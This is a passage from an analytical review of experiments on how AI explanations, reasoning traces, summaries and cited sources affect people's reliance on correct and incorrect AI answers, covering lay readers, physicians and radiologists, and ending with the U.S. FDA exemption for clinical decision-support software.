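A simple calculation shows why the costs matter. Suppose a maze takes S minutes to solve and its path takes V minutes to check. The AI is right with probability p, and a mistake is as bad for the reader as losing L minutes. If solving always works and checking always reveals an error, the expected costs are:

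- accept the answer unread: (1 − p)L
- solve the maze alone: S
- check the path, and solve the maze if the path is wrong: V + (1 − p)S

The table uses invented times to show how large L must be before the reader does better to solve or check than to accept the answer unread:

| Case | S | V | AI accuracy (p) | L needed without a path | L needed with a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 3 min | 0.25 min | 80% | 15 min | 4.25 min |
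| Hard maze, written path | 3 min | 2 min | 80% | 15 min | 13 min |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 0.2 min | 0.1 min | 80% | 1 min | 0.7 min |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, better AI | 3 min | 0.25 min | 98% | 150 min | 15.5 min |

The highlighted path makes a large difference in the hard maze, while the written path makes very little. The last row shows a risk with tools that are usually right. A reader may reasonably skip even a 15-second check unless a mistake would be fairly serious. Fok and Weld similarly argue that someone who is 60% accurate is right to defer to an AI that is 99.999% accurate, even if the AI is wrong that time.

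The experiments made it easier for explanations to help, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, which reasoning displays often lack. In a follow-up study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the error more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw this version. But a real tool that could recognise the illegal move could also avoid suggesting that exit.

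### Checking a maze and checking a patient

In the maze, the reader follows the line from the entrance to the exit. If the line crosses no walls, the answer is right and she doesn't need to explore other paths. If it crosses a wall, she knows the AI's argument has failed, but she still has to find the right exit. Fok and Weld add that a path may not help with a different question about the same maze. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one doesn't show that the other two are farther away.

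Suppose a program predicts that an 82-year-old woman will be back in hospital within a month, and lists its main reasons as heart failure, three admissions in the past year and living alone. Her doctor can confirm all three in a minute, but many patients with the same history don't come back. To judge the prediction, he has to weigh everything else he knows about her, including information the program didn't have. He would have to do the same work to make the prediction himself, so checking the list only adds a minute.

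Even a perfect assessment can't establish whether a patient will return, because that hasn't happened yet. If 70% of such patients return, a doctor who predicts that all of them will is wrong about 30% of them. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will commit another crime. An explanation can sometimes expose a bad reason for such a prediction, but it can't confirm the prediction the way a path through a maze confirms an exit.

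Some medical advice is easier to check. The dose in the kidney example depends on a few facts from the chart and a known formula, so the display shows most of what a reader needs to check it.

### Results that checking costs do not explain

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted path would also reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, but they found no clear difference between showing it and showing only the answer. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but the theory is too flexible if researchers can decide which tasks were hard enough after seeing the results.

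The theory also doesn't easily account for harm. If highlights make checking no easier, people should do about as well as they would with the bare answer. Yet on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. The effort of checking also can't easily explain why similar highlights had the opposite effect on the book reviews. In the apartment experiments, the weights led people to miss a mistake, and a short note about unusual layouts removed the effect. To count information overload as another burden, the theory would need to predict when extra information will overwhelm people.

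Empty explanations are another difficulty for the theory. In the small food-recommendation experiment described earlier, they raised trust about as much as real ones, although they gave people nothing to check. The theory seems to need to treat persuasion separately. Explanations that are easy to check can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while a convincing argument can make people more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, whether or not they can check the argument. This would also fit the written maze paths, which were hard to check but did not increase overreliance. They were lists of directions and did little to argue for an answer, unlike the LSAT explanations, which were written to support one.

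In a stricter test, researchers would first time how long people take to solve each problem alone and to check each explanation. Before the main experiment, they could use those times to predict which explanations will reduce overreliance. They could also give another group equally long explanations that don't help with checking.

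## Experiments with the reasoning traces of language models

Unlike the older explanations, a language model's trace often contains failed attempts, checks and second thoughts, so a reader who can't solve the problem might still notice that the model had trouble with it. But a trace is also long and fluent, and it might only make people more willing to accept the answer. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on this question, although two of them used text that only resembles a trace.

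### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from the engineering entrance exam described earlier. For each problem, the reader saw an answer from DeepSeek R1 and judged whether it was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people saw different displays:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
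- the answer with a summary of that trace, in under 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it is correct, which DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also from DeepSeek V3.

For the one-sided explanations, the prompt told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the last display, the prompt always asked for reasons for and against the answer. When an answer is right, V3 has no mistake to report, so it has to make up possible ones. In the paper's example, R1 solves an integral correctly, and V3 argues against the answer by warning that the result would change if a later step came out as −1 instead of 1.

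The summaries could also leave out useful work. In the same example, R1's trace checks whether a symmetry rule always holds and then proves it, but the summary applies the rule without the proof.

The table gives the shares of right answers (H) and wrong answers (F) that each group accepted. Discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) follow from those two rates.

| Display | H | F | Judgment accuracy | d′ | c |
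|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing. The full trace raised H by 14.6 points and left F almost unchanged, which fits poorly with the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". d′ was also slightly higher with the full trace than with the arguments for and against, and accuracy was about the same, although according to the abstract only those arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

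Palod and colleagues add that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but by their figures the summary did too. The one-sided explanation comes closest to the abstract's description because it led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, though the increase was much larger for right answers.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with the full trace and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which also reports that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that the answer alone had the highest rate and attribute this to readers' limited knowledge.

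### How precise these figures are

Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A rate near 50% from 100 judgments has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 14 points. Rough intervals for the effect of the full trace, compared with the answer alone, are:

| Measure | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
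| H | +14.6 points | +2 to +28 |
| F | −0.2 points | −14 to +14 |
| d′ | +0.42 | −0.09 to +0.93 |

The trace probably did make people accept more right answers. Its effect on their acceptance of wrong answers is much less certain, and could be a considerable rise or fall. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person judged four right and four wrong answers and some people are more accepting than others. Two of the four wrong answers were also the same for everyone, so half of every F depends on how people reacted to those two mistakes.

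The significance tests in the paper's appendix all compare the arguments for and against with another display, so none compares the full trace with the answer alone. In two of the tests, the arguments for and against did better. Judgments were more accurate with them than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the arguments for and against (p = 0.017).

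Both results come from a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. Simpler comparisons in the same appendix are less conclusive. The 7.3-point advantage in accuracy over the answer alone, for example, has an interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The regression's intervals also look too narrow. With 96 judgments in one group and 100 in the other, the standard error of the log odds ratio should be at least 0.29, but the published interval around 1.73 implies about 0.23. The simpler comparisons are therefore safer to rely on, and they leave open whether the arguments for and against helped.

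### When readers found the trace helpful

After judging each answer, readers said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which came from a model that had not produced the answer, compared with 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces.

For the full trace, the published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of answers that people accepted:

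| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 0.20 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 0.82 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. A confusing trace may have made them more cautious. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had already rejected an answer may have been reluctant to call its reasoning helpful.

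The effect of the trace may also depend on what readers already know. Before they saw the AI's answer, people said whether they could solve the problem:

| Reader's own view | Accuracy with answer alone | Accuracy with full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% |

People who could not solve the problem did better with the trace, while people who thought they knew the answer did worse. But few people said they knew the answer, and the 63.6% figure could reflect just 7 correct judgments out of 11, so the idea is worth testing on people who can contribute more of their own reasoning.

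### Law school questions in a chat

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 American adults ten logical reasoning questions like those on the LSAT. In one, participants had to choose which of five statements most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Each question appeared beside a chat window with an AI. Participants had to send the AI at least one message per question and could then discuss the question with it for as long as they liked.

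The researchers used two models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, and chose questions on which each model scored 5 out of 10. They had predicted that seeing any form of reasoning would improve people's scores.

| | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
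| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

Comparing the summary with the answer alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. Their scores differed by 0.07 of a question, with a rough 95% interval from −0.37 to +0.23, so the summary improved scores slightly at most, although it significantly raised trust. People who saw summaries took longer, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43, but they spent some of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

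Because the AI was right half the time, scores could also have stayed equal while both H and F rose. Fernandes and colleagues do not report H or F.

People who saw full traces scored 0.72 questions lower than people who saw only the answer. But the full-trace condition also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and hid the answer behind a button. The two models scored the same on these questions, but they may have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made.

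Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, because it gave people a chance to think before seeing the answer. If so, the trace itself did more harm than the scores indicate. But people might also have misread a long trace and moved on without checking the final answer. The researchers recommend a follow-up that compares one model's full traces with summaries of those traces.

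Participants' comments suggest another explanation, which is that the full-trace group may have copied more of the AI's answers. Someone who copied every answer would score 5, so more copying would pull the average towards 5. In the full-trace group, 35% described relying on the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. About 10% of the full-trace group described the trace as a burden, and some people asked the AI to shorten it.

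### Why people overestimated their scores

All three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly. The full-trace group gave almost the same average estimate as the answer-only group, but overestimated its score the most because it did worse. People's estimates were also a poor guide to who had done well, with a correlation between estimated and actual scores of about 0.1 or lower in every group.

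Confidence in individual answers was not much more informative. All three Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 for constant 50% confidence.

The researchers looked for a cause using a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. They tested whether the displays led to overestimation through trust in the AI or through how interesting and exciting people found the experience. When they included both, only interest and excitement predicted overestimation. For each display, the estimated effect through this route was about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly 0.14 of a question. The full trace had a larger remaining effect of 0.25 standard deviations, or about half a question.

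Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake the pleasure of reading fluent text for a sign of their own competence. Their analysis is weak evidence for this because people rated the experience after the task, and those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason. Trust and enjoyment were also closely correlated (0.65), so their effects are hard to separate. Summaries did not significantly increase overestimation either, which left little for enjoyment to explain.

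Users who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (correlation 0.18), so asking people how carefully they think would not have identified the users who judged their scores most accurately.

### A fact that the AI lacked

Like the nurse in the kidney example who had seen the patient, a person working with an AI often has information that the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) set up this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* and asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and decide whether to hire each of 40 candidates.

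For the first 20 candidates, both the person and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the person also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. The formula for the correct decisions gave personality fit a weight of 1.5, experience 1.2 and education 1. The researchers chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

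People made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but didn't learn during the experiment which decisions were correct. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. The others also saw either one paragraph of reasoning or a longer version with three alternative reasons.

To produce these paragraphs, the researchers had a model rewrite Gemini 2.5 Pro's original reasoning as three reasons supporting the final decision. They told the model to write in the first person, as if the decision were still open. For the short version, they kept only the first reason. The result was closer to a one-sided explanation than to a raw trace, and any doubts in the original may well have disappeared.

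In the paper's printed example, one stated reason is that the company has hired people with the lowest education rating only when they had exceptional experience. But only one person in the ten past cases has that rating. The cases also include two people with identical ratings for education and experience, only one of whom got the job. The information the AI had could not explain that difference, though the missing rating might.

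| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gain from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in all groups used the extra rating and became much more accurate. Those who saw reasoning gained less, and the difference was statistically clearer for the longer version (p = 0.002) than for the short one (p = 0.042).

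These effects are small. In the second half, reasoning led to less than one additional agreement per 20 decisions. The longer version reduced the gain by 3.2 points, or about two-thirds of a decision in 20. People who saw it still kept more than four-fifths of the gain, so "crowds out" in the title is a strong description of the result.

The smaller gain may also be partly due to higher accuracy in the first half, because the gain is second-half accuracy minus first-half accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people and the AI had the same information, because people relied more on an AI that was better than they were. The rest of the difference may come from people relying too much on the AI after they had better information than it did.

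We would expect this if the reasoning mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI. But the study does not report H and F, so it can't show whether people also became worse at telling the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

### Explanations written to persuade

If displays work mainly by persuasion, more persuasive text should make people follow the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students had passed a course, and half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's own predictions were about 67% to 69% accurate for the students and 72% to 76% for the incomes.

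Some people saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. GPT-4o wrote every explanation after giving its prediction. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The researchers expected persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but explanations had no significant effect on it (p = 0.44). People did follow the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The effect of the somewhat persuasive version was less certain, and the most extreme version had no clear effect, possibly because its exaggerated language put people off.

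Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. With explanations, people followed more wrong predictions, and the increase was at least as large as for right predictions. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. It fits the claim in the abstract by Palod and colleagues better than their own trace results do. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions.

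If the AI is right 70% of the time, a 5-point rise in how often people follow its predictions, right or wrong, adds only 2 points to their accuracy. With 80 people seeing each kind of explanation, the study could easily miss a change that small. The gain may disappear if people also become worse at rejecting wrong predictions.

About 30% of people who saw only the prediction did better than the AI, as did 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation. For those who saw the two persuasive versions, the figures were 23% and 24%, but the differences were not statistically significant. People also took longer to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only when the full text had appeared.

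### Evidence and ordinary conversations

Many people who use AI can look for evidence elsewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a 2026 fact-checking experiment in which Warren and colleagues gave participants this option. Participants saw a claim with an AI's verdict and level of certainty, and could open two passages of evidence before accepting or declining the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

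People found both kinds of explanation useful and rated them about equally. They found them especially useful when the AI was right or highly certain. But in the exam experiment, people accepted 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that controlled studies can isolate the effect of one feature, while users in ordinary conversations encounter several at once. For example, a chatbot might give a confident answer, show its reasoning and cite a source in the same reply. Records of these conversations show what users write next, but usually not what they believe or decide.

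### How the results compare

The table shows the change each display made compared with the AI's answer alone. The trust column uses a scale from 1 to 5, and the other numbers are percentage points. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study and display | Trust rating | All AI answers accepted | H | F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: full trace | – | +7.2 | +14.6 | −0.2 | +7.4 |
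| Palod and colleagues: summary | – | +1.2 | +5.6 | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| Palod and colleagues: one-sided explanation | – | +8.7 | +13.6 | +3.8 | +4.9 |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | – | 0.0 | +7.3 | −7.3 | +7.3 |
| Fernandes and colleagues: full trace, different model, hidden answer | +0.19 | – | – | – | −7.2 |
| Fernandes and colleagues: summary | +0.22 | – | – | – | −0.7 |
| Chen and colleagues: short reasoning, second half | – | +4.0 | – | – | 2.0 less gain from extra rating |
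| Chen and colleagues: longer reasoning, second half | – | +4.4 | – | – | 3.2 less gain from extra rating |
| Marusich and colleagues: written explanations | – | higher, clearest for neutral text | higher | higher by at least as much | no significant change |

Accuracy with the full trace was 7.4 points higher in one study and 7.2 points lower in the other. Readers' own knowledge might explain the difference. The exam readers scored close to chance without the trace, so following it could not lower their scores much. On the law school questions, people who saw only the AI's answers already outscored the AI by more than one question, so following it more closely could lower their scores. Following the AI was also riskier for the hiring managers once they had information that it lacked.

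But the studies also used different models, tasks and interfaces. A better test would show people answers from one model, either alone, with its full trace or with a summary of that trace. It would include people who can solve the problems and people who can't, and report H and F for each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in F, researchers would need about 390 judgments of wrong answers for each display within each group. If everyone judged four wrong answers, that would take at least 98 people per display, about four times as many as in the exam experiment.

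## Clinical decision support: trials and legal requirements

Most readers in the exam and law school experiments could not easily check the AI's answers. Doctors often can, because they know the subject and can examine the patient or the scan. If expertise protects people from convincing wrong answers, trials with doctors should show it.

Many of these trials compare doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors a language model and left others with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors got median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, and that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Trials like this measure the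 effect of having access to a model, so they can't isolate the effect of its explanations.

### Radiologists and three kinds of display

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the explanations in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each radiologist saw 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4 in different formats:

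- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes. In the table, a radiologist "accepted" a diagnosis if her own answer matched it, so the figures include cases in which she would have reached the same answer alone. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

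| Display | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Right diagnoses accepted (H) | Wrong diagnoses accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 88.9% | 28.3% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 92.4% | 30.4% |

(The paper reports acceptance separately for cases with right and wrong explanations. The table combines the two where the percentages reveal the number of cases, and otherwise gives both.)

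Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning steps were the most accurate. They scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them judge whether the model was right and override its mistakes.

The acceptance rates do not support the second part of that conclusion. Radiologists accepted 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses with the steps and 34 of 120 without them. A rough 95% interval for the difference is −10 to +14 percentage points, so the steps could have helped or harmed somewhat. There is no sign that they helped when GPT-4 was wrong, and radiologists did clearly worse only with the list.

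The gain came from cases in which GPT-4 was correct. Asking it for steps changed its diagnoses as well as the display, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One more correct diagnosis in 20 adds about 4.4 points at the diagnosis-only group's acceptance rate. The other 2.8 points came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for errors in the diagnoses and explanations, radiologists still scored higher with the steps than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.016). The second analysis included only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these cases with the steps and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the steps had no significant effect.

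The regression may make the steps look more helpful than they were, because it treats a faulty explanation as a disadvantage. Half of GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses in the step-by-step format came with a faulty explanation, but radiologists accepted those diagnoses 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% for those with a correct explanation. They seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the steps, much as readers of the moral explanations were influenced more by the verdict than by the reasoning.

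The poor result for the list is surprising, since doctors learn to compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This can explain only part of the result, because in three of the seven cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The wrong diagnoses also differed between formats, and some of those in the list may have been harder to reject.

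This experiment is still the best evidence against the claim that visible reasoning steps always make people accept more errors. With the steps, experts accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, and the exam readers did the same when they saw a full trace. But the experiment doesn't show that steps help experts catch mistakes, and it included only four wrong diagnoses with steps. The explanations averaged 189 words and came from an older model that the researchers had prompted to reason step by step. Traces from newer models can be far longer.

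The radiologists were also much better than the exam readers at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their d′ was 1.79 with the diagnosis alone and 1.94 with the steps, compared with 0.16 and 0.57 in the exam experiment. Some of this difference comes from the task, because a radiologist who types in her own diagnosis is unlikely to match a wrong one by chance, whereas an exam reader who guesses will accept half of the wrong answers.

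### Heat maps from biased models

An earlier trial tested explanations that accompanied systematically wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. They then saw predictions from ordinary image models and from deliberately biased ones. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

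| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant places, which clinicians had a chance to notice. Yet the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, and even that gain could easily be chance (95% interval −2.7 to +7.2).

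### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

A doctor might find it easier to check advice against a medical text than against a heat map. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA, which looks for relevant passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook and then answers from them. Forty-six physicians in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they:

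1. chose an answer alone
2. saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer
3. kept or changed their own answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers with citations. They changed 110 wrong answers to right and 23 right answers to wrong. Nobody saw CORA's answer without citations, so the effect of the citations cannot be separated from the effect of the answer itself. Some of the improvement could also have come from looking at the question a second time.

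To see when physicians relied on CORA well, Chanda and colleagues used the two measures that start from the reader's own answer. The table gives the cases in which exactly one of the two, physician or CORA, was right at first:

| Physician's rating of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to its answer (RAIR) | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
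| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians accepted CORA's advice much more readily when they thought a citation supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. If the share who gave up a right answer is treated as the false-alarm rate, the response criterion (c) falls from +0.91 without perceived support to −0.56 with it, and sensitivity (d′) falls from 0.99 to 0.34. These values are rough because some cells contain very few cases, but they look more like a shift toward accepting advice than an improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

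Following the citations was still a sensible policy. When at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144 disagreements (84%), compared with 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. The physicians would have done better in these disagreements if they had always switched to CORA's answer. But following the citations fails when a passage is about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that did establish the answer.

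The researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians may therefore have rated passages more generously because the answer had already persuaded them, rather than being persuaded by the passages. The researchers asked them to rate support separately from whether they agreed with the answer, but agreement may still have affected the ratings. A stronger experiment would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic. The evidence on how physicians responded when they were right and CORA was wrong comes from only 48 decisions.

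The study shows that a doctor can read and judge the evidence for an answer and still be misled by it. It does not test reasoning traces, because CORA showed sources instead.

### Does experience or training protect doctors?

The clearest figures on experience come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced group on many cases they could probably have rated correctly alone.

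Teaching people about AI might also offer protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside other resources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

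Doctors who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Only half of the second group's cases had flawed recommendations. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the other half, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations.

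Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger than the averages.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a course. It doesn't show whether the course reduced the harm, because everyone had taken it. The groups differed only in whether some advice was wrong, so the trial also doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI or whether the explanations in the recommendations mattered.

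Information about the specific case seems to help more than a general warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

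The physicians saw the benchmark score and the rating together, so the gain could come from either. But the benchmark score is the same for every case, so only the rating could point to the particular recommendations that were wrong. The benefit therefore probably depends on whether the other models can detect the mistake. Here the researchers had planted it in the text, but a mistake that all the models share would get a green light.

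### Advice in Kenyan clinics

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of such a system in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, rather than a trial, where doctors know that someone is assessing their decisions. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe on their own. While writing up a visit, they could press a button to send the notes to GPT-4o and get advice. Between July and September 2024 they did so in 36,670 consultations, nearly half of the total. Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

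The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, or 7.8%. In 67 of those, the final record reflected the harmful advice, either fully (25 cases) or partly (42). Follow-up reviews found no resulting injury to patients. In 118 encounters, the advice led clinicians to remove all or part of a risk that had been present in their first notes.

Agweyu and colleagues compare these figures as shares of the opportunities. Clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, which suggests they followed bad advice more readily than good. But these percentages are hard to compare. In the researchers' audit of the 37 cases with the most serious safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician kept that treatment, the harmful advice was "reflected" in the final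 record even though nobody had changed their mind. Many of the 37 were also matters of judgement, and one reviewer had contributed 10 of them.

Clinicians ignored the AI more often than they deferred to it. They made no changes in response to it in 917 encounters (62%). In 362 encounters, they kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice, more than five times the 67 encounters that involved overreliance. Checking only for overreliance would miss these cases.

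The evaluation did not test explanations. Clinicians could choose from several types of response, but the researchers reviewed only the longest, which ran to several paragraphs. The evaluation also had no group without AI. The figures therefore show how often harmful advice reached the record in these clinics, but not whether clinicians would have caught more of it with a shorter answer or with visible steps.

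### The American exemption for reviewable software

In the United States, a tool's legal status can depend on whether a professional can review the reasons for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and much medical software counts as one. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts software that meets four criteria:

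1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, with the intent that the professional should not rely primarily on them.

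FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version that was three weeks old. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets each criterion. The exemption covers only tools for professionals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the earlier January version, notes that the guidance still does not address decision support for patients.

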